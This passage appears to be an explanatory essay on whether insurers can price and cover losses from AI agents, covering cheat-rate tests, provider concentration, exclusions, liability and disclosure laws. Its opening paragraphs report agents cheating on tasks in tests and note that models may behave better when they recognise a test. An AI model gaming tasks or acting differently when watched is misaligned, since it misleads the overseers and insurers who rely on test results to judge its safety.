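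Recent tests support Trout's claim that insurers could tell systems apart. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, measured how often agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so an insurer would need to know the exact model a company uses, as well as the model's maker and the company's revenue and industry.

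However, a model that cheats in a test won't necessarily cause an insured loss. Even the worst model could be safe if it only summarised public documents, and the best could cause a disaster if it controlled a company's payments. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Insurers would have to compare test scores with later claims to set discounts for each score, and the models would probably have changed before there were enough claims.

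Trout is probably right that insurers could price agents' safety better than they priced cybersecurity, but Schwarcz and Wolff better explain what insurers usually do when customers can choose a less demanding policy. A fair way to test their disagreement would be to see whether insurers that offer repeated testing gain customers while other insurers are cutting prices.

### Shared providers and very large losses

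Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. This concentration makes the risk harder to insure, even if each customer is careful.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year, and rarely less than $80 million or more than $120 million. If instead the losses come only from flaws in three AI models, each used by a third of the customers, and each model has a 1% chance a year of a flaw that costs all its users $1 million, the average is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 97 years out of 100, and in nearly all the others it owes $3.3 billion at once.

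Developers can reduce this danger by keeping a second provider's model ready, which helps during an outage but not after a flawed agent has sent the money. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures that begin with the model provider. An insurer that excludes these failures has less reason to demand safeguards against them, even though they could hurt the most companies.

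Such an exclusion is also hard to apply. After an agent makes an expensive mistake, the insurer has to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in the customer's setup. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the model alone and checking what documents and instructions the customer's system had added. This may be impossible without detailed logs, so insurers have a reason to require them even if they are unsure how many losses logs prevent.

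Private insurers could not pay for the very largest disasters. Trout and colleagues expect them to cover almost nothing above about $50 billion in losses from a disaster such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Trout says OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against them.

### What each side wants from governments

Both sides want companies to disclose more. Schwarcz and Wolff praise SB 53, the California law that makes large AI developers report their risks and safeguards. They don't want the government to wait for insurers to collect data on AI incidents, as it did for about twenty years with cyberattacks. Trout also supports the law. Trout and colleagues also ask governments to require reports of severe AI incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database for less severe ones.

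Schwarcz and Wolff disagree more with Trout about liability. They fear that heavier liability would lead insurers to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Trout accepts that this happens, but thinks clearer rules would reduce it. He would make AI developers pay for catastrophes whether or not they had been careless, which would leave less to dispute in court. He points to American factories, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers responsible for injuries to workers. But the states did this mostly in the 1910s, and machinery improved a great deal before injury rates halved, so the law and the insurers may explain only part of the decline.

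For the largest risks, Trout proposes requiring the main AI developers to carry catastrophe insurance, preferably from a mutual they own together. A captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, would not qualify because it would have little power to stand up to its owner. The government might have to cover losses above a certain size. Trout thinks it would probably pay for a disaster anyway, and that agreeing to do so in advance would let it ask for safeguards in return. If it charged too little for this cover, though, it would be subsidising the risk.

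Trout and colleagues also want regulators to set a deadline for insurers to end silent coverage of AI. Insurers could meet it by excluding AI from every policy, which would reveal the gap in coverage without making any agent safer.

Independent audits could supply some of the facts that both sides find lacking. Illinois will be the first American state to require large AI developers to undergo them every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An insurer could use an audit to judge how carefully a developer tests its models. The audits won't cover the thousands of companies that use those models, so an underwriter will still have to ask each one what its agents can delete, buy or send without a person's approval.
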